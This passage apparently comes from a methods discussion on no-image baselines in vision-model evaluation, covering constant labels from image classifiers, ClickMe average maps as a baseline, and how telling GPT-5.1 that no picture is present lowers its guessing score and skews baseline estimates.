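Networks that only label photographs are less exposed to this problem. They receive no question, so they give a blank input the same label every time, and that label is right for about one ImageNet photograph in a thousand. The average ClickMe blob is a similar baseline for their importance maps, because it shows how much agreement is possible without looking at the photograph.

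The wording of a no-image test also affects the score. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no picture and asked it to guess, it did markedly worse than when they left the picture out without saying so. An experimenter who measured the baseline by asking for guesses would therefore set it too low and attribute to the picture answers that came from the text.
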